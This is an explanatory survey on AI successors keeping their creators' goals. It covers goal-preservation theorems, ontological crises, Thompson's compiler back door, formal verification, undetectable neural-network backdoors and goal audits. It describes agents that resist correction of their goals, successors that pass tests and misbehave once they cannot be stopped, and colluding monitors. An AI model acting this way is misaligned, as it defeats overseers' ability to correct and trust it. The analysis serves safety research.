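Even agents with the same utility function can favour different outcomes. If the function counts "paper clips that I make", each agent prefers a future in which it makes the paper clips itself. Agents with different utility functions can also have the same preferences, since doubling every number in a utility function, or adding 5 to each, changes none of the agent's choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent with consistent preferences between gambles acts as if it maximised the average of some utility function u. The only other functions that represent the same preferences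 have the form au + b, where a is positive.

Having the same goal requires more than ranking the outcomes in the same order. Suppose a successor differs from its creator in the worked decision only in valuing a bad handover at 0 instead of −10. They still agree on which outcome is best and which is worst. But when the successor decides whether to build its own successor, it will hand over if the probability of a good handover is above one third, while its creator would require 85 percent.

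### Goals that refer to their owner

If an agent wants "my reward to be high", an exact copy of it wants its own reward to be high and doesn't care about the original's. Although the two programs are identical, their interests are opposed whenever they compete for something that brings reward.

Suppose there is enough steel for 100 paper clips, and the creator can make only 60 before a deadline. A faster successor could make all 100. If the goal is that paper clips exist, the creator should build the successor and let it have the steel. If the goal is "paper clips that I make", a successor with that goal will want the steel for itself, and the creator may end up with none.

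Whether a copy shares its creator's goal can depend on how the goal refers to the creator. If the creator is called AI1 and its goal is "metal that AI1 bends", a copy that still takes "AI1" to mean its creator will work for AI1. If the goal is "metal that I bend", the copy will compete with AI1, because "I" now refers to the copy. To pass that goal on, the creator would have to replace "I" with its own name. Similarly, when an agent rewrites itself, "my reward" may or may not include the reward of the version that runs tomorrow.

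Salib expects self-referring goals to be the usual result of training. A reward for every paper clip that anyone in the world makes would teach a system very little, so designers reward it for the ones it makes itself, and it will probably learn a goal about those. This doesn't seem to follow. In a training environment where the system is the only maker, "paper clips that I make" and "paper clips that exist" earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not favour either goal.

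### Why agents would want to keep their goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions unless something counteracts the tendency. An agent's goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it, so the agent has a reason to keep that goal and, by the same reasoning, to give it to a separate successor.

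Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to also play checkers, because it would then play less chess. But a system may accept a new goal if the alternative is worse for its present one, as when a defeated military system accepts changes that preserve some of its goals rather than be destroyed. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, but has a 90 percent chance of being shut down unless it agrees to spend half its time on checkers. It would play 100 games of chess on average if it refused and 500 if it agreed, so it should agree.

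### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent can replace its utility function or its policy, the rule that selects its actions, at every step. It values a future by adding up the utility of each step, with later steps counting for less:

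u(step 1) + γu(step 2) + γ²u(step 3) + …,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. What the agent does with its power to change itself depends on which utility function it uses in this sum and which policy it expects to be acting.

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, whatever changes it makes to itself.
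- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts the future with the policy it will really have after the change.

In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose ten games remain, a win is worth 1, and later games count as much as earlier ones. The agent expects to win six games if it keeps its goal. After the change, it would have no reason to play well and would win an average of 0.5 of the ten games.

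| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent ends up with a goal that any future satisfies. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no wish to change, but it may damage itself by accident because it sees no disadvantage in doing so.

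The theorem concerns the realistic agent. It assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications, and that the agent starts with an optimal policy. Every action the agent takes is then optimal by its *original* utility function, whatever policies it later adopts. Suppose a new policy would act badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the present one, and the agent does not adopt it. The same argument applies at each later step.

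The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. The new theorem covers all optimal policies of a realistic agent.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the agent's own utility function. The chess agent's goal is to receive a high reward, so it could still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. The theorem therefore establishes what kind of successor a realistic agent would want, but not how the agent could recognise such a successor if it were smarter than the agent itself.

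### When the agent's choices are slightly wrong

The theorem assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculated how quickly an imperfect agent's losses can grow. They compared agents that choose imperfectly with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. If an agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, then by step t its self-modifications can cost it, in the worst case and up to a constant factor,

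ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

until it has lost everything there was to gain. If utility is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the most an agent can gain from any point onwards is 10. With ε at 0.01, the formula reaches that limit at step 67. A loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now counts for less than 0.01 today, so an agent that overlooks differences of that size may accept it.

An error of 0.01 in the utility function itself has a much smaller effect. The agent can lose about 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this loss does not grow with time, because the agent protects its slightly wrong goal as carefully as it would protect the right one. These are worst cases for agents with no outside correction, and Tětek and colleagues don't suggest that every imperfect agent would do so badly.

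### Does rationality require keeping a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational. An agent that abandons a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but once it has done so it no longer has that goal, so it never fails at a goal it has at the time.

A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and the wall will stay unpainted. The critic holds that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing to prevent one.

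The critic's reply seems right if wanting a blue wall means wanting the wall to be blue on the second day, whatever one wants by then. A realistic agent values the future this way. Southan and colleagues deny that rationality alone requires an agent to do so, and they don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals. Either way, the theorem is useful to a designer because it identifies a way of valuing the future that makes an agent keep its goal.

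### When the successor uses different concepts

A utility function assigns values to states of the world as the agent describes them. A more capable successor will often describe the world differently, and its creator's goal may then have no clear meaning. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the model of the world in which an agent states its goals and makes its predictions. In the paper's example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

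Defining the goal by what the agent's sensors report can avoid the problem, since the possible reports stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and sensor reports are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A goal about the agent's own sensor reports also refers to the agent itself, so a copy wouldn't share it.

de Blanc's alternative is to translate. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s of the new model corresponds to state t of the old one. The value of s is then

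the sum over all old states t of φ(t | s) × U(t).

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions that make each model a good simulation of the other. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations each model predicts for the agent.

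He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation the program found matches each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It splits the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The right end keeps its value of 1 and every other cell is worth 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

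For some goals, whether a translation is correct depends on what the designer meant. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells. The same translation gives the new middle cell a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth cell a value of 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if the designer meant "next to the right end" and wrong if the designer meant "third from the left". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the four-cell model, so the old goal doesn't determine which one the designer meant.

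The method works only for small models with the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc presents it as a first attempt. Levine points to more recent work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on *natural latents*, which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other. But a creator usually wants a successor that predicts some things better than it can. The creator would then have to check a goal stated in concepts it lacks, much as an agent with only the four-cell model has no term for the middle cell.

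### Would a capable AI refuse to build its successor?

People who worry about advanced AI often assume that a system able to improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib, a law professor, argues that such a system would face the same danger that people face when they build AI. The usual case for that danger rests on three claims, none of which depends on the builder being human: high ability is compatible with almost any goal, most goals give an agent reasons to seek power and resources, and it is hard to give an AI the goal one intends.

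An AI can copy the objective function, the formula that scored it during training, but its successor may still end up with a different goal, because what a system learns to want may differ from that formula, as with the keys and chests. In Salib's example, the formula rewards making paper clips, but the first system, AI1, has come to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same formula, and the successor finds that casting is more efficient and comes to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but AI1 would see the result as a disaster. To pass on what it really wants, AI1 would have to find that goal among the billions of parameters in its own network, which nobody knows how to do.

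Salib's forecast depends on when an AI acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, building a more capable system, and giving that system the right goal. Salib argues that they would probably arrive in that order, because each seems to require most of what the previous one did, plus more. An AI with only the first two would stop improving itself. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to the AI systems, which would give people time to solve the problem first.

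**An AI may solve the alignment problem.** A commenter on *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM*, an online post that makes a similar argument, points out that an AI could inspect itself and experiment on its own copies far more easily than people can study themselves. A reader of the post *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that if the problem is only just beyond human reach, a slightly smarter machine might solve it. Salib accepts that an AI that solved alignment could improve itself without fear. But its successors would share the AI's goals, and people would be no safer if those goals were bad.

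**Competition may force an AI to build a successor.** One objection to the post on capabilities research was that an AI may expect another company's system to go ahead if it refuses. In the worked decision, keeping control was worth 1. If refusing means that a rival's successor with some other goal will probably take over, keeping control might be worth only −8, and the required probability of a faithful successor falls from 85 percent to (−8 + 10)/(3 + 10), or about 15 percent. Universal refusal is also fragile, since if 50 systems could each build a successor and each had an independent 95 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse is about 8 percent. Developers can also retrain a system until it stops refusing, as the post concedes.

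Salib replies that AI systems might avoid such a race by showing each other their code, as in open-source game theory, and that there may be only a few of them at first. The suggestion about showing code is in tension with the rest of the argument, because if AI1 can't find its own goal among its parameters, a rival will have trouble finding it there too. Salib acknowledges that understanding the relevant code may be hard.

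**An AI's goal may be easy to pass on.** An AI that speeds up its hardware or copies itself needs no new training, and if its goal is about the world, the copies share it. Salib answers that goals that refer to the agent itself would turn copies into competitors, that large groups often act against their members' aims, and that even a big increase in speed could change an agent's priorities. A creator might also pass on its goal through training data it writes for its successor. According to a reply to the first post, a successor that shares only some of the creator's goals can still be worth building. If an AI can achieve 10 units of what it wants alone, and a successor could achieve 100 but would devote only 30 percent of its effort to the creator's goal, the successor is worth 30 units to the creator, provided the rest of its work does no harm.

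Salib's argument shows that an AI has no automatic reason to welcome a more capable successor. The forecast of a plateau is much less secure, because it holds only if the AI cannot pass on its goal by any method, no rival will go ahead, and the AI has a say in whether people build the next system.

### Faithful copies of a mistaken goal

If a creator passes on its goal exactly, it also passes on any mistakes in that goal. A system that has learned to value keys for their own sake, and that values the future realistically, will want a successor that values keys. It can check its successor thoroughly, find no fault, and hand over control to an agent that the system's human designers did not want.

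*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI may well improve itself without changing in ways people would like. What counts as an improvement depends on what the AI already wants, and a system that values keys has no reason to see that as a flaw.

Everitt and colleagues accept this as a drawback of realistic agents. If designers specify the first utility function wrongly, the agent will resist later attempts to correct it. Designers might instead let the utility function change as the agent learns what people want, but a realistic agent judges that arrangement by its current function and will want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning.

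## What proving a successor's goal would require

A creator that knows which goal it wants its successor to have can try to prove that the successor has it. The proof has to establish that what the successor does serves the goal. Finding the goal written in the successor's code isn't enough, since a delivery drone's program, for example, might store the right address in a variable that the flight routine never reads. A proof about the successor's behavior would be enough even if nothing in the code looked like a goal.

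The creator can rely on such a proof for a handover only if five things are true:

- The code that the creator examined is the code that will run.
- The goal has a specification.
- A model of the world links the successor's actions to the goal accurately enough.
- A proof exists, and somebody can find it.
- The successor stays within the conditions that the proof covers.

### The code that runs

A creator usually examines source code, but a computer runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that a compiler can add behaviour that appears in nobody's source code. The method has three steps:

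1. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler's source so that it would recognise the program that checks passwords at login and add a back door, a second password that let Thompson log in as any user.
2. A further alteration made the compiler recognise its own source and add both alterations whenever it compiled a clean copy.
3. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting executable and deleted the alterations from the source.

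Thompson's compiler turned clean source for the login program into a login program with a back door. It also turned clean source for the compiler into a compiler that would insert the back door again, so each generation passed on the fault without containing it in its source. One of Slepnev's commenters had argued that nobody can fake the source code when an agent modifies itself. Thompson's compiler is a kind of exception, because an agent can have its successor's genuine source and still start a program that doesn't match it.

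Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes a test that detects this attack. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was compiled from its own source, the test works as follows:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code will look different from the suspect's, but it should behave as the source specifies.
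2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the output, bit by bit, with the suspect executable.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden back door, it and the new compiler implement the same source code, so they produce identical files from the same input. A back door shows up as a difference between the files. The test requires that the suspect compiler always give the same output for the same input, as most compilers do. Wheeler proved formally that the test works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one corrupted on purpose.

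The second compiler only has to be free of tricks that affect this test. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. But a creator that builds the second compiler with the first one may lose this protection.

Passing the test shows only that the source accurately describes the executable. The source may still contain a fault or a bad goal. The hardware may also be corrupt, and comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Wheeler cites University of Michigan researchers who in 2016 demonstrated a way for a single employee at a chip factory to sabotage a processor.

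Agents that didn't build each other have the more basic problem of knowing whether the code they are shown is the code the other agent runs. In open-source game theory, programs receive the opponent's code as input, and most papers don't explain how an agent would verify it. An agent could let another agent inspect its computer, but the inspector might be looking at a modified copy while the original runs somewhere else.

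Some of the missing tools are under development. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), a research plan from a British public funding agency, proposes using cryptography and secure hardware to let AI agents inspect each other's code and bind themselves to future actions. Secure hardware is already practical but gives weaker guarantees, while the cryptographic methods are still impractical for many uses. Either approach might establish which program produced an answer, but it would not rule out that the same party has other programs working for it elsewhere.

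### A specification of the goal

The conditions about the specification, the model and the proof correspond to the three parts of a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can be a black box. The paper argues that tests cannot give comparable assurance, and notes that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

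A specification is fairly easy to write for some tasks. If an AI system translates a program into another programming language, the new program should do what the old one did and contain none of the security flaws on a given list. Engineers already prove that certain robots avoid collisions.

A rule such as "never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether advice does harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice the system *believes* to be harmful, but then someone would have to find out what the system believes. People also sometimes disagree about whether anyone has been harmed.

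A measurable substitute for harm can track it well in ordinary circumstances but stop doing so when a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a medical assistant that must keep hospital admissions low could advise sick people to stay at home. A more capable successor needs a more exact specification.

A creator could try to learn the specification from data about human choices. But even an unlimited amount of such data usually fits several different goals, and the learned goal is usually hard to interpret. The creator could then prove that the successor meets the learned goal without anyone having checked what that goal means.

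Specifying less often helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using conditions that are simpler to state, even if they are stricter than safety requires, and writing rules for a whole system instead of its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly when a camera image shows a pedestrian, but a designer can still specify what a safe car does on the road. The researchers also propose easier targets, such as DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

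Limited rules of this kind leave out most of the creator's goal, and a successor that does nothing satisfies many safety specifications. Still, proving that a successor is harmless can change the decision to hand over. In the worked decision, the creator needs an 85 percent chance that the successor is faithful before handing over. A proof that an unfaithful successor would be useless rather than harmful would lower that threshold to about 33 percent.

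### A model of the world

Without a world model, a proof can only show which outputs a program gives for which inputs. It could show that a car's program sends the command to brake whenever the sensor reports an obstacle within 20 metres. Whether the car stops in time also depends on the sensor, the brakes and the road.

The guarantee is then only as good as the model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that one should expect the system to meet its specification with probability at least

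(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The arithmetic is the same as for a long chain of handovers. If ε is 0.1 percent, the probability falls to about 37 percent over 1,000 steps. A creator that wants its successor to run for years therefore needs either an extremely accurate model or regular chances to check again.

The model needs facts that nobody can derive from physical laws, such as the facts about human cells that determine whether a molecule is toxic. Human behaviour is even harder to model, because a program that could predict it accurately would itself be a very capable AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model should allow for a range of human behaviour and that the verifier should prove the system safe for all of it. The wider the range, the less the system can do. For example, a car that had to be safe whatever pedestrians did could never drive past a crowded pavement at normal speed.

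Critics often object that the real world is too complex to model as accurately as such a proof requires. Supporters of this approach give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. Second, if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate models must be possible. Third, every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit.

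The reply about dangerous AI systems seems weaker than the other two. An accurate model inside a successor doesn't help a creator that cannot read it or state its goal in the model's terms, like de Blanc's agent with its corridor of four cells. Planning also requires predicting only one course of events, while verification has to cover every course that the successor's actions might lead to. The point about assumptions is fair, but a stated assumption can still be false.

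### A proof that somebody can find

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Serving the creator's goal is a property of this kind, so the theorem appears to rule out checking a successor's goal altogether.

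As in Moser and colleagues' argument about improvements, the reason is that a program can run the checker on its own code and then behave in a way that contradicts the checker's result.

But a creator only needs a checker that never approves a bad program. The checker can reject any program for which it has no proof, even if that program is good. The creator can also choose what kind of program to build. For example, every program in a language without loops, like Tennenholtz's, is certain to finish.

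The creator could also put the complicated part of a successor inside a small, simple shell. In a lift, any program could decide where to go next, as long as a few lines of code around it pass commands to the motor only when the doors are shut. The creator can prove that these lines work without examining the rest of the program. A long plan usually has no quick test like checking the doors, so the creator would need a proof about the plan or the program that produces it.

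The creator does not have to find the proof itself. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code*, which lets an operating system run code from a supplier it does not trust:

1. The operating system's designers publish a safety policy, for example that the code may use only certain parts of the computer's memory.
2. The supplier writes the code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
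3. The operating system works out from the machine code which statement needs proof, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.

The supplier does the difficult work. For example, the supplier has to find a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, while the operating system only has to check that the statement does what the proof requires. Necula and Lee tried this with small programs that filter network traffic. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code could then run without further safety checks. The operating system doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false proof fails the check. It doesn't have to trust the supplier's compiler either, because the proof is about the machine code.

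Checking a proof can take far less computation than finding one. A program checks a 1,000-symbol proof by reading it and applying fixed rules. If the language has 50 symbols, a blind search for a proof of that length may have to try up to 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a number with 1,699 digits. Real searches are much more efficient, but they can still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could rely on a proof by understanding the checker, without understanding the proof or the AI system it is about.

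They expected AI systems to take over the search for proofs, but general AI systems improved so quickly that the main programme working on the proposal, Safeguarded AI, has changed course. It belongs to ARIA, the agency that published *Scaling Trust*. ARIA (2025) said in November of that year that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its mathematical tools and would broaden the tools instead. The revised plan describes an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the tools will first have to prove their value in cybersecurity. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is moving to an advisory role.

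Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because security properties of software are among the easier ones to specify. Duclaux and colleagues needed only about two months for their largely AI-written Lean project. As proofs become easier to find, more of the remaining difficulty lies in specifying what the creator wants and modelling the world the successor will act in.

### Staying inside what was proved

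A proof that a car is safe on dry roads does not cover ice. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want self-driving cars to carry monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions are about to fail, the car switches to a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees only essential safety rules.

This depends on having something safe to switch to. A car can usually pull over, but a successor that is running a power grid cannot simply stop. A capable successor is also likely to change its surroundings, and Dalrymple's group advises designers to assume that powerful AI will create situations with no precedent. People may change their behaviour around it too, as drivers might by becoming more aggressive near self-driving cars once they are used to them.

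Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs could still be valid, because they covered a model of the computer that left those properties out. In response, Dalrymple's group suggests building up from simple hardware components, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering.

A proof about a program also stops applying when the program changes. If the successor can rewrite itself or build a successor of its own, the specification has to cover that too. It could forbid changes, which would give up much of what makes a successor useful. Or it could require a proof with every change, as Amin proposes. The guarantee then carries over to each new version or successor, but only as long as the successor cannot alter or bypass the program that checks the proofs.

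### When the creator knows only part of the code

A creator will often be unable to read or understand a successor's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues study how much players can achieve in program games with partial information. Each program's transparency map gives it a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent may have submitted.

A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change its move without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, there must be another program that looks the same to the opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief.

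One theorem covers program equilibria in which each player submits a single program instead of choosing among several at random. If both players can deviate undetectably, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To prove this, suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. Player 1 can replace its program with one that looks the same to player 2 but defects. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates, and player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 3, which means the original programs were not in equilibrium. Conversely, if each player submits a program that always makes its equilibrium move, neither has a reason to switch.

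Information about an opponent is useful only if it helps predict what the opponent will do. If every company builds both programs that cooperate and programs that defect, knowing which company built the opponent is not enough to predict whether it will cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version, which is closer to the case of a creator choosing a successor that somebody else supplies. If only player 1 has undetectable deviations, player 1 still makes its best reply to player 2's move in every such equilibrium. In the example of Alice and Bobble, the company's best reply to blind trust was to take her savings. If Bobble can make its system do this undetectably, there is no equilibrium of this kind in which Alice trusts it. The result does not apply if nobody designed the successor to win the creator's trust, because then nobody is choosing its program for gain.

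### How much transparency is enough?

Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases between no information and full information in an experiment that used the eight programs and the payoffs from their earlier equilibrium calculations. They adapted each program to work with beliefs about which opponent it faces. For example, the adapted DupocBot adds up the probabilities of the opponents it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a set caution level, such as 80 percent.

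Two kinds of signal were used to vary how much the programs could learn about each other. Behavioural signals make it hard to tell apart programs that act alike against the eight opponents, and code signals do the same for programs whose source code has a similar structure. The transparency level is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a signal with a level of 48 percent provides slightly less information than one and a half such questions.

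The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. The researchers tested levels one percentage point apart.

| Caution level | Behavioural signals | Code signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 60% | 29% | 20% |
| 70% | 44% | 37% |
| 80% | 48% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and 80 percent caution, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling and both players cooperated about 20 percent of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

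More cautious programs need more information about their opponent. A program that requires certainty needs complete information, because anything less leaves some chance that the opponent is a program that defects. Less cautious programs are less safe. Unlike the original, the adapted DupocBot can be exploited, because its opponent may be a program to which it assigned a low probability.

The exact numbers depend on the choice of eight programs and on the earlier assumption that DupocBot cannot prove that certain searches fail. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it also occurs in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single threshold.

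Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in this game as something to prevent, because they are concerned that AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead. A creator that has several successors monitor one another faces the same problem. Making the successors easy to read helps the creator, but it may also help them cooperate against it, unless only the creator can read them.

### What a test can support

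Testing is a form of partial transparency. A creator that tests a successor sees only what it does in the test situations. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a program can then change its behaviour in every other situation without detection. Tests can therefore deter a supplier from cheating only if the successor cannot distinguish real situations from tests.

Where that condition holds, tests can be good evidence. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, in conditions just like those it will face in use. A car that averaged three failures per million miles would have only about a 5 percent chance of that record, so this car's true failure rate is probably lower. But if the car's program can recognise a test drive, the record is evidence only of how it behaves on test drives.

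Repeated testing will probably catch a program that is only fairly good at recognising tests. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it thinks the situation is real, and it mistakes a test for reality 10 percent of the time. Its chance of passing 50 independent tests is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. But the program can wait for better evidence that the situation is real. It might misbehave only after a certain date, or only when it controls more money than any tester would risk.

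The handover itself may show the successor that it is no longer being tested. A creator can simulate many situations, but it cannot actually give up control during a test. If the successor can detect whether its creator is still able to stop it, it can behave well until the creator no longer can. More tests in which the creator keeps control would not expose this strategy. The creator would have to find the part of the program that depends on whether the successor can still be stopped, which it can do only if it can read the program.

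## Checking the goals of trained neural networks

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, and a creator cannot tell what goal a network has by reading its complete program. A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetical steps that use billions of numbers called weights. A training program sets these weights. It starts with random values, compares the network's outputs with a target or a score, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats this a vast number of times. The network's goal is a by-product of these shifts and is not written in any line of code. The training data may well describe the goal that the creator wants, but different goals can fit the same training, as they did for the system that learned to collect keys.

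A trained network's weights are like the executable in Thompson's compiler example, and the training code, data and random starting values are like the source. Unlike a sound compiler, which produces a program that does what its source specifies, training produces whatever happened to score well. Repeating the process with independent tools exposes a corrupt compiler, but repeating a training run would cost as much as the original, and different random numbers would give different weights.

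Still, the weights are a complete description of what the network computes. A creator that has them can run the network on any input, record the numbers it produces at each intermediate step (its *activations*), alter those numbers to see what changes, and compare the network with earlier versions. Someone who can only send the network questions sees only its answers.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test finds

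Even complete access to a network may not reveal a behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The network is accurate on every sample the bank tries. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

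They prove two theorems about such back doors. The first covers any classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, but only when testers can run the network without looking inside it. Such testers cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored network's output differs from that of the original, clean network, even if they can run both. The theorem assumes that there are digital signatures nobody can forge without the key.

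The second theorem covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and cheats only in its choice of random numbers. No polynomial-time algorithm can then distinguish the network from an honestly trained one, even if the company reveals the random numbers it used. A difference exists, but finding it would take too much computation. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the theorem for two simple kinds of network. The proof for one assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a densely connected group planted in an otherwise random graph.

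If these assumptions hold, no efficient inspection can certify that a network of either kind is free of back doors. The bank still has some defences. It could supply the random numbers itself, or demand a proof that the company trained the network correctly, although producing such a proof takes much more computation than training honestly. Neither measure is enough if the company also designs the training procedure. Training the delivered network a little further may not help, because a back door based on signatures can survive it. Adding random noise to each application can work, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the company's alterations are.

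Others have since taken the idea further. Draguns and colleagues wrote a back door directly into a model's weights in 2024, and in 2025 Christiano and colleagues described back doors that no efficient defence can stop when the attacker chooses the network's function freely. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit in the other direction. It concerns attackers who can influence training only through the labels on some examples, so that the network learns to misbehave whenever an input satisfies a secret rule. The argument is short:

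1. The attacker labels a number of examples by the secret rule and trains a network on them. The network then recognises new inputs that satisfy the rule, say 95 percent of the time.
2. A defender obtains equally many examples labelled by the same rule.
3. The defender runs the same training procedure, which contains no other secret.
4. The defender now has a network that recognises the rule as reliably as the attacker's does.

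So a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples is also too hard to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographically hard rule.

A bad goal that arises by accident in training is probably learnable in this sense, since nobody wrote a secret key into the weights. But Kaneko's defender needs examples of the misbehaviour, and a successor that behaves well until its creator can no longer stop it provides none in time.

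### Audits for a planted goal

How well investigators can identify a network's goal depends on their access and on how the goal got into the network. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from reward models (programs that rate answers during training), including exploiting their known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about this goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it. Their methods included searching the training data, looking for recognisable concepts in the activations, and getting the model to reveal itself in conversation. The fourth team, which could only query the model and had no training data, did not find the goal.

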